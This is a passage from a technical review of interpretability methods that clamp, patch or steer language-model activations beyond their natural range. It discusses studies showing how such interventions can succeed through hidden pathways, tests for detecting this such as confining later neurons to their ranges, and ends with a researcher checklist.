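The network outputs A if the sum of the three is positive. Classes A and B each have two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the intervention adds this vector to each B state.

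| State | h | r₁, r₂, r₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention turns both B states into A, so its success rate is 100 per cent, but that rate doesn't show that the intervention works differently in the two states. In the first, it works entirely through r₃, which is inactive on all four natural states. In the second, it works through r₁, which is also active on a natural A state.

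As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving each altered state to the nearest point between the natural A states. In this example, both altered states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. This removes the false success but also the other success, so requiring natural-looking states can discard results that do not depend on a silent unit.

Grant and colleagues extend the example to show a change that the test misses. They add a class C with the score r₃ + v − 1, where v depends on the surrounding context. For the first B state, the best of the other scores is 0.25 both before and after the intervention, so C wins if its score exceeds 0.25. Normally r₃ is 0, so v has to be above 1.25. After the intervention r₃ is 0.5, so v only has to be above 0.75. If v is 0 in every test prompt, A and B tie after the intervention, the example counts the tie as A, and the intervention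 appears to do what the researcher intended. In a context where v is 1, the altered network answers C, but the original network would not.

Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling one out would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice. A chatbot with a clamped bridge feature might behave as expected on every prompt tested but go wrong on a subject nobody thought to include.

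### Whether the harm matters depends on the claim

In a conference talk on the same work, Grant and colleagues distinguish the claim that a researcher has found *a* pathway that does X from the claim that the researcher has found *the* pathway that does X. A hidden pathway can make the second claim false but doesn't undermine the first.

In the network with y = a + 4·ReLU(a − 5), clamping a to 10 correctly shows that y equals 30 at that value, but it would be wrong to infer that y is normally three times a. Both conclusions rest on the same experiment, so we can judge whether the experiment is sound only after the researcher has stated a conclusion.

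Whether an out-of-range value leads to a wrong conclusion also depends on how detailed the claim is. Adding 10 × (1, 1) to the input of the matrix above leaves its output unchanged, so it does not affect a claim about the whole layer. Within the first row, however, one product rises by 10 and the other falls by 10, so a claim about either product alone could be wrong.

Cancellation of this kind can mislead even when every value is ordinary. In another of Grant and colleagues' examples, the output is

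y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so they cancel and the sign of y depends only on h₃ and h₄. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Clamping h₂ in the first state to 3, its value in the second, gives y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The sign flips as if the network had received the second input, although h₂ normally has no net effect on the sign. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, though it could occur if the natural inputs vary in only a few directions.

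### The dispute over dormant routes

Whether real networks contain such misleading routes was already in dispute. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, begin with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, and the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

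Patching a direction v replaces only the part of h that lies along v with the corresponding part from another input. If x is 1 and the other input is 5, patching h₃ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected unit h₁ differs between the inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant unit h₂. Both patches give the same output, so the output alone can't show which direction the network uses.

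A clamp can exploit a dormant unit even more easily, because the researcher supplies the value instead of needing a disconnected unit to provide it. Clamping h₂ to 2 also gives an output of 5.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying who John gave something to. The correct next word is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". They trained a direction in the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task. Patching this direction should make the model act as if the names had appeared in the opposite order. They repeated the search in the residual stream just after that layer, which is known to carry the information about order.

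The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
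| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. In the neurons, removing the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, and that direction cannot reflect anything the layer learned.

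They expect the problem to be common, because it requires only a layer of neurons between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The neurons' activations will usually vary with the signal between those components, and some direction in their activation space can usually write to that signal. In GPT-2 Small, a layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

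Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network spreads information over many neurons, and that a good method should find them. They also argue that the evidence for the effect in real language models is weak.

Wu and colleagues argue that h₃, the genuine route in the three-unit network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Without that part, patching from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, which is 20 per cent of the proper change. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40 per cent, more than the genuine one. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining direction to a length of 1. This restores the full effect for both directions, although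 they say it would make the loss larger. With or without rescaling, the test cannot identify the genuine route in this small network, but it did clearly separate the two locations in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They object that the percentage reduction in the logit difference can be large even when the change is trivial. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent cuts the logit difference by about half.

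That objection is correct in principle but matters little here. The untouched model favoured the correct name by about 3.5 logits on average, or odds of 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7 per cent leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues note that several components usually share a task like this, so a few effects of that size combined could change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is more convincing. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the larger GPT-2 XL to change its answers to factual prompts. For example, they tried to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching from a sentence about the Colosseum. They trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may only reproduce one answer, so its success or failure is weak evidence about how the model stores facts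 in general.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the axes of the three-unit network makes the misleading direction look genuine, and that layer 8 might contain two meaningful signals that cancel, though they think it more likely that the layer plays no real part in the task. Their experiments show that a patch can succeed without following the natural mechanism, but not how often this misleads researchers. Liu and Chen later tried to answer that question with measurements on several models.

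### Neurons that serve several concepts

Clamping to extreme values also amplifies errors from units with more than one role, such as Bricken and colleagues' neuron that responds to both citations and Korean text. On ordinary inputs, other neurons can cancel the part of its output that doesn't fit the text.

Suppose neuron P adds its activation to both a "Korean" signal and a "citation" signal, while neuron Q adds its activation to the Korean signal and subtracts it from the citation signal. On Korean text, both neurons have an activation of 2, so the Korean signal is 4 and the contributions to the citation signal cancel to 0. If a researcher clamps only P to 2 on an English text, both signals are 2. If later layers respond to the citation signal only above 5, this stray citation signal has no effect. Clamping P to 20 raises both signals to 20, and the model may start to produce references.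 The researcher could easily conclude that P is a citation neuron, or that the model treats Korean and citations as related.

SAE features reduce this problem but don't remove it. A dictionary usually has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If two feature directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, clamping one to 5 adds 0.5 along the other. Clamping it to 50 adds 5, which may affect later layers in the same way as a real occurrence of the second concept.

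Unintended effects can also grow faster than the size of the intervention. Liu and Chen cite a result by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that estimates from patching contain interaction effects, which increase with the distance between the original and patched activations. Gated neurons may be one reason, because they multiply two readings of the residual stream. A clamp that shifts both readings slightly can change their product roughly in proportion to the square of the intervention's size, until normalisation limits the change.

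A single direction may also describe the concept poorly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose training examples differed in a consistent direction, and Braun suggests that it fails when a straight line is a bad approximation of the model's representation. If the natural states lie along a curve, a straight line stays close to them only for small steps.

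### The case for large doses

Researchers still have good reasons to use large values. The first is that larger effects are easier to detect. Suppose a unit clamped to the top of its natural range raises the logit of a word by 0.1, and the word normally appears in 1 per cent of replies. The rate rises to 1.10 per cent, and detecting that increase reliably would take about 150,000 sampled replies with the clamp and as many without it. If clamping the unit to ten times that value raises the logit by 1, the rate rises to 2.7 per cent, and about 1,000 replies in each condition are enough.

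Insisting on small interventions can also favour the wrong results. In Liu and Chen's experiments, interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway were often closer to natural states than those that succeeded legitimately. Liu and Chen suggest that a small intervention may be enough to change the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change of answer often requires a larger one.

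The argument from sensitivity is much weaker when the researcher can read the logits. The researcher can then see a change of 0.1 without sampling, and can average over prompts to check whether it is consistent. A researcher also can't calculate a small effect from a large one. In the network where clamping a to 10 gives 30, scaling that result down to a = 3 would predict 9, three times the true value. Large values are useful for finding units worth studying, but measuring the ordinary effect of those units still requires small values.

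The other defence is that these objections don't refute a claim about what a unit *can* cause. Liu and Chen accept that out-of-range computation may be fine when the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control a behaviour. Makelov and colleagues say the same about editing facts. An editor is allowed to alter the model, so an edit can use a dormant route, but its success doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact. Wu and colleagues go further and regard a well-supported case of a dormant route as interesting evidence about the network's causal structure, since the route is part of the trained weights even if no ordinary input uses it.

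This defence is sound, but the claim it protects can be weak. Almost any unit that reaches the output can have some effect if clamped to a high enough value, so a claim about what a unit can do needs to state that value and compare the unit with others. The claim also covers only the effect the researcher measured. Someone who clamps a feature to control a deployed model usually needs the model's other behaviour to stay the same, and a dormant change can break that condition even if the feature does control the intended behaviour.

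## Testing whether a result depends on out-of-range activity

A researcher who clamps a unit in a real language model has no reference answer for whether the effect came through a hidden pathway, because nobody has a complete account of the model's natural mechanism. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to trained models, so they knew which interventions had used one and could check different tests against the correct answers.

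### Planting the pathways

The experiments tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on choices between two words. In the agreement task, the models continued phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the gender task, they continued phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Each intervention altered the residual stream at one word and one layer. It counted as successful if the model then gave the answer that fits a paired prompt, such as "she" for a prompt about a queen.

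Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later layer of neurons, u is a fixed direction, and b is a threshold slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. If that highest value is 4 and b is 4.3, the unit is silent on every prompt, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes u·x to 5 gives the unit an activation of 0.7. Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and scaled them so that overshooting by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3.

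They connected the units to the answer in four ways:

- **Silent:** the units write directly to the logits.
- **Hijacked:** the units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- **Distributed:** the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range:** the units drive 128 existing neurons, each capped so that it never leaves its natural range. Only the combination of their values is unnatural.

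Liu and Chen compared the answers with the planted units on and off to find which mechanism an intervention worked through. They called an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it succeeded with the units on but the answer flipped with them off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions, some on unaltered models for comparison, using patching, steering and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to swap between inputs. None of the interventions overwrote a single neuron with a constant, so applying the results to clamping goes beyond what the study tested.

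### Distance from natural states is a poor guide

An obvious test is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored this and other tests by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 5 and 2, and two genuine ones score 3 and 1. The wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the test tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

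The table gives the range of scores across the four models. The nearest-neighbour measure is the distance to the closest natural state. The local-PCA measure, which Grant and colleagues had used, is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 closest natural states. Algorithm 1, also theirs, takes the part of the altered state that lies outside the natural ones, adds it to the model's states on 32 ordinary prompts, and records the largest change in the logit difference. The last two rows are versions of Liu and Chen's own test.

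| Test | Gender, single neurons out of range | Gender, only the combination unnatural | Agreement, single neurons out of range | Agreement, only the combination unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Confining later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
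| Projecting later layers first | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, both distances were worse than guessing for every model and every kind of pathway. Discarding the most distant successes would have removed more genuine results than false ones. The distances were more useful when failed interventions were included, although researchers interpreting an experiment usually have a success to explain. With failures included, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding interventions in which the planted units supplied most of the margin between the two answers.

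Distance thresholds also flag harmless divergence, which later layers ignore. In a small synthetic network, thresholds low enough to catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases also flagged at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones. Algorithm 1 flagged only 4 per cent of the harmless cases, because it measures the unnatural part's effect on the output.

### Confining later neurons to their natural range

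Liu and Chen's test, which they call Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at the layers after the intervention:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and group the runs by answer. For each later neuron and each answer, record the range from the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile of its activations.
2. Run the model with the intervention, and note the answer and its logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the run with the same intervention, but confine every later neuron to its range for that answer. A neuron above its range moves down to the top of it, and a neuron below moves up to the bottom. Work layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the previous ones.
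4. Measure the new logit difference, LD′, and calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD′)) / median |LD(x)|

The numerator is how much of the logit difference disappears. The denominator is the typical size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts x, so an HPC of 1 means that the drop is as large as that typical size.

For example, the network y = a + 4·ReLU(a − 5) answers "bridge" when the total of y and the other units' contributions exceeds 8, so the margin is the total minus 8. If the other units contribute nothing, clamping a to 6 gives a total of 10 and a margin of 2. Confining the later ReLU unit to its natural value of zero then reduces the total to 6 and the margin to −2. This lowers the margin by 4, so HPC is 2 if a typical margin is 2. If the researcher instead clamps a to 4 while other units contribute 5, the total is 9 and the answer is again "bridge", but the later unit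 outputs zero, so HPC is 0. The clamp at 4 is also out of range, but the answer does not depend on unusual later activity.

Where pathways pushed single neurons out of range, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. It was almost certain to do well on the silent pathways, because confining a normally silent neuron to zero is nearly the same operation that defines the correct answer. The hijacked and distributed pathways were a fairer test, and it scored as well on them. A stricter version, which confined only neurons that are active in fewer than 1 per cent of natural runs, scored only 0.51 to 0.77 on these pathways. Grant and colleagues suggest checking which normally silent neurons have switched on, but this would miss many pathways that run through neurons the model ordinarily uses.

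The test also needs to change the later neurons, not just observe them, because unusual activity may have no part in the decision. Only the second run, which confines that activity, can show whether it does. Measuring how unusual the later activity was, without confining it, gave scores of 0.57 to 0.94 on the same pathways.

### When only the combination is unnatural

The test's main weakness is that it treats each neuron separately. Suppose the activations of two later neurons always add up to 3 on ordinary inputs, as in (3, 0) or (1, 2), and that a sum above 4 would push the model towards "bridge". An intervention that produces (2.5, 2.5) gives a sum of 5. Both neurons are within their range of 0 to 3, so confining them to it changes nothing and HPC is 0, even though ordinary inputs never produce this combination.

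The test's scores on in-range pathways therefore fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen then tried moving each later layer to the nearest point on a surface fitted through similar natural states before confining its neurons. In the example, this moves (2.5, 2.5) to (1.5, 1.5), which restores the sum of 3. The scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and to 0.85 on the agreement task in Qwen. Scores on the gender task stayed near chance, at 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

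This gap is a problem for anyone who clamps units, because a clamp within the natural range can easily produce an unnatural combination of activations. A low HPC is good evidence that no later neuron had to leave its range to produce the answer, but much weaker evidence that the network reached the answer in its usual way.

### Searching for success finds hidden pathways

Training an intervention to succeed made the problem worse. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that push single neurons out of range. On the gender task, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes came mostly through those pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen.

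A researcher who tries thousands of units and clamp values and keeps those with the strongest effects is selecting for success, even though clamping doesn't involve training a direction. If some of those units can affect the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, the selection will favour them. This risk is lower when a unit is chosen for what activates it, before anyone has seen its effect.

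### Results from unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how common such pathways are, so Liu and Chen ran the test on unaltered models and counted successes with an HPC above 1. For ordinary patching, steering and distributed alignment search, these made up at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task, and Qwen had none.

They also barred the search from using the direction it had found before and the directions in which natural states vary most. In Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples when only the strongest direction of variation was excluded. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, which suggests that they did not come through a hidden pathway. The simplest explanation is that the genuine signal is spread over many directions, as Wu and colleagues argued in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues.

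Qwen was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task had an HPC above 1. All of these came from interventions at the last word of the prompt, where replacing the whole state produced no such cases. The model normally uses the later neurons involved, but the interventions drove them beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the true route is unknown without a planted pathway, and because confining neurons can exaggerate the loss when other parts of the network react.

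The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the test can miss cases. In models with planted pathways, the threshold of 1 caught 80 to 94 per cent of successes that used the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination was unnatural. The threshold can also miss a flipped answer when the decision is narrow. If the intervention produces a margin of 0.6 natural margins and confinement reduces it to −0.1, the answer flips, but HPC is only 0.7, which is below the threshold. The test covered only neurons at the last word, so it would miss a pathway through attention or another word. In the two largest models, it covered only every second layer. The natural ranges came from the same short templates as the interventions.

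Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. Their averages over many configurations are more trustworthy than the result from any one configuration.

### Applying the test to a clamp

To use HPC on a clamp, the researcher first has to reduce the clamp's effect to a choice between two answers, such as "bridge" and "road", and needs ordinary prompts that elicit each answer. The confinement must start after the clamped unit, or it would undo the clamp. If the clamp acts at every position, the confinement should too.

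A clamp can score high even if its effect doesn't take a new route. Suppose a later neuron copies the clamped unit, and both range from 0 to 3 on ordinary inputs. Clamping the unit to 6 raises the copy to 6, and confinement trims it to 3. The decision loses part of its margin, although the signal took its natural route at twice its usual maximum. Also running the stricter version, which doesn't confine neurons that are often active, helps distinguish this case from a new route. A high strict score means the clamp has switched on neurons that are normally silent, but if only the ordinary score is high, the clamp may be exaggerating a natural route or hijacking one.

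The test is less informative at very large clamped values, because many neurons are likely to leave their normal ranges, and confining them all to those ranges will remove much of the effect however it arises. The test works better at moderate values, just beyond the point where the effect appears.

### Repeating the effect at ordinary doses

HPC requires recording thousands of neurons, but three simpler checks can be done with the tools for an ordinary sweep. The most useful is to repeat the experiment with values inside the unit's natural range, such as its median and 95th percentile where the concept is present. Effects there are small, so the researcher should measure the logit difference on the same prompts with and without the clamp, then average the changes. If the average change is 0.1 and the changes vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 200 prompts are enough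 to detect it reliably. Detecting the effect by counting words in sampled replies would take far more runs.

A straight line fitted to the outputs at small clamp values also predicts the outputs at large ones. In the network y = a + 4·ReLU(a − 5), the line predicts an output of 10 at a clamp of 10. The actual output is 30, and the hidden pathway, 4·ReLU(a − 5), contributes the extra 20. In a transformer, normalisation also makes the response nonlinear, so a gap between the predicted and actual outputs justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway.

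If the effect disappears or reverses when the unit is clamped to values in its normal range, researchers should not use the large clamp to explain normal behaviour. If the effect remains, they still have to consider whether the clamp created a combination of activations that doesn't normally occur. This is less likely if they clamp the unit on inputs where related units are already active.

### Finding real inputs that reach the same value

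Another check is to look for ordinary text that activates the unit as strongly as the clamp did. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) follows a common practice by searching about a million tokens from 16,000 web documents for the texts that most activate a unit. That sample is small for rare features, and would contain only about 70 tokens on which Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature is active.

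If some inputs naturally bring the unit to the clamped value, the researcher can check whether the model behaves on them as it did under the clamp, and whether lowering the unit's activation on those inputs weakens the behaviour. For example, if the bridge feature reaches the clamped value on a page about the bridge, but lowering it doesn't change the text the model produces, then something else is producing that text or compensating for the loss.

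Matching the unit's value does not reproduce the whole state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, for models with smooth activation functions and ordinary random starting weights, the probability that any prompt exactly reproduces a steered state is zero. They reason that there are only countably many prompts, so the states prompts produce are countably many points in a continuum, and a shifted state almost surely matches none of them. The same reasoning should apply to most clamps.

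The theorem covers tiny shifts as well as huge ones. A state that no prompt produces exactly may be so close to a natural one that later layers process both in the same way, which would make the theorem a less serious objection to clamping than it may appear. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their result does rule out defending an extreme clamp on the grounds that some unusual prompt would have put the model in exactly the same state.

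### Looking for smooth growth

The third check is the shape of the dose-response curve. If the effect starts within the natural range and grows steadily beyond it, the same computation may well be responsible throughout, whereas a sudden change suggests that a different computation has become active. Log-odds are better to plot than probability, because a single token's probability can rise and fall even when nothing unusual happens, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found. Even log-odds stop changing linearly at large doses, as in the tests by Bigelow and colleagues.

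A jump doesn't prove a hidden pathway, because natural states may have gaps between them. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved in small steps from one natural activation to another, keeping the vector's length constant, and measured how fast the output of the next few layers changed. It changed slowly near each activation and quickly in between, as if a ridge separated two basins. Artificial vectors with the same average and spread usually had no ridge between them. Ridge height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. A clamp could therefore cause a jump by moving the state over such a ridge, from one natural kind of state to another.

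Jumps can also come from taking a straight path between states that lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. When the researchers moved the activation along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and at times unrelated words became more likely than any day. Over four tasks of this kind, outputs along the fitted curve stayed on average 2.8 times closer to natural ones than outputs along the straight line did. Clamping a single unit always moves the state in a straight line, so it can cause the same jumps.

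Smooth growth also doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The function y = a + 4·ReLU(a − 5) bends at a = 5 but doesn't jump, and a sweep with wide steps could miss the bend. The shape of the curve is therefore the weakest of the three checks, though it requires no extra runs once the sweep is done.

### Keeping the edit near natural states

A researcher can try to avoid creating unnatural states rather than test for them afterwards. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *In-Distribution Steering* by choosing a separate steering strength for each token. They collect activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour, reduce them to a few dimensions, and measure how far a steered activation is from their average, scaled by their spread (the Mahalanobis distance). They use the largest strength that keeps this distance within the 95th percentile of natural distances,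 or the one that comes closest if none does.

In one dimension, this is the same as clamping to the top of the natural range. Suppose the desired activations average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is two standard deviations above the average, which is 10. An activation of 1 gets a push of 9 and an activation of 4 gets a push of 6, so both end at 10.

In open-ended writing with six models, the adaptive method corrected an average of about 54 per cent of the replies that had lacked the desired behaviour, while steering with a fixed strength of 1 corrected about 32 per cent. The adaptive method's text was slightly less fluent, with an average perplexity of 4.7 compared with 4.3 for the fixed strength. A rival adaptive method without the distance limit corrected 18 per cent at a perplexity of 7.7, and some of its replies broke down into fragments.

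Finlayson and colleagues also adjust the steering strength for each input, aiming for the basin of the desired language. When they steered from English to Chinese, adjusting the strength produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength.

For interventions that involve training, there is Grant and colleagues' penalty for unnatural states, which they call the counterfactual latent loss. They average natural states that have the properties the edit is supposed to produce, and call the result h*. If ĥ is the edited state, the penalty is

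½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The penalty is smallest when the edited state has the same length and direction as the average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight brought the edited states closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of a hidden pathway but does not remove it. A clamp involves no training, but the same formula can be used to compare a clamped state with the average state on texts about the concept.

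Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activity in the later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that came mostly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty steered the search towards the natural route only when the search could use the directions that carry the genuine signal. When they barred the search from those directions, at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came through planted pathways.

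Luo and colleagues repair activations after they have been edited. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise step by step, on a billion residual-stream activations from Llama models. They mix a steered activation half and half with random noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result resembles a natural activation but keeps much of the intended meaning. In tests with 500 SAE features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the repaired activations produced text that expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency. Larger diffusion models, trained with more computing power, gave better repairs.

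In an experiment on one unit, this repair may change the value that the researcher chose, because the diffusion model changes the whole vector. The researcher therefore has to measure the unit's activation again. The repair also alters activations that nobody has steered, which raised the language model's loss by 0.05, so a fair comparison needs an unclamped run with the same repair.

All of these methods except Liu and Chen's penalty measure naturalness where the edit is made, and distance measures taken there were very poor at identifying false successes. In-Distribution Steering also keeps only about 40 per cent of the variance when it reduces the dimensions, and it does not limit the edit in the dimensions it discards. These methods are useful for getting fluent text at a given strength of effect, but their output needs the same tests as any other intervention when it is used as evidence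 about the natural mechanism.

### A checklist

1. **Write down the claim.** If it is only that the unit can cause the effect, state the value and the inputs, run the random-unit controls, and skip to step 9.
2. **Measure the natural range** on text that resembles the test prompts.
3. **Repeat the clamp inside that range,** using logit differences on paired runs. Without an effect there, do not claim that the unit normally causes the behaviour.
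4. **Find real inputs** on which the unit reaches the clamped value. Check that the behaviour occurs on them and weakens when the unit is lowered.
5. **Plot log-odds against dose,** with small steps wherever the slope changes.
6. **Confine later neurons to their natural ranges** and record how much of the decision disappears and whether the answer flips. Run the strict version too, and confine an untouched run on new prompts to make sure that the ranges are not too narrow.
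7. **Project later layers onto natural states** and repeat step 6, to look for unnatural combinations. Treat a clean result as weak evidence.
8. **Plant a known pathway** in a copy of the model and repeat steps 6 and 7, to learn what they would have caught.
9. **Report every dose and every check,** including the ones that failed.
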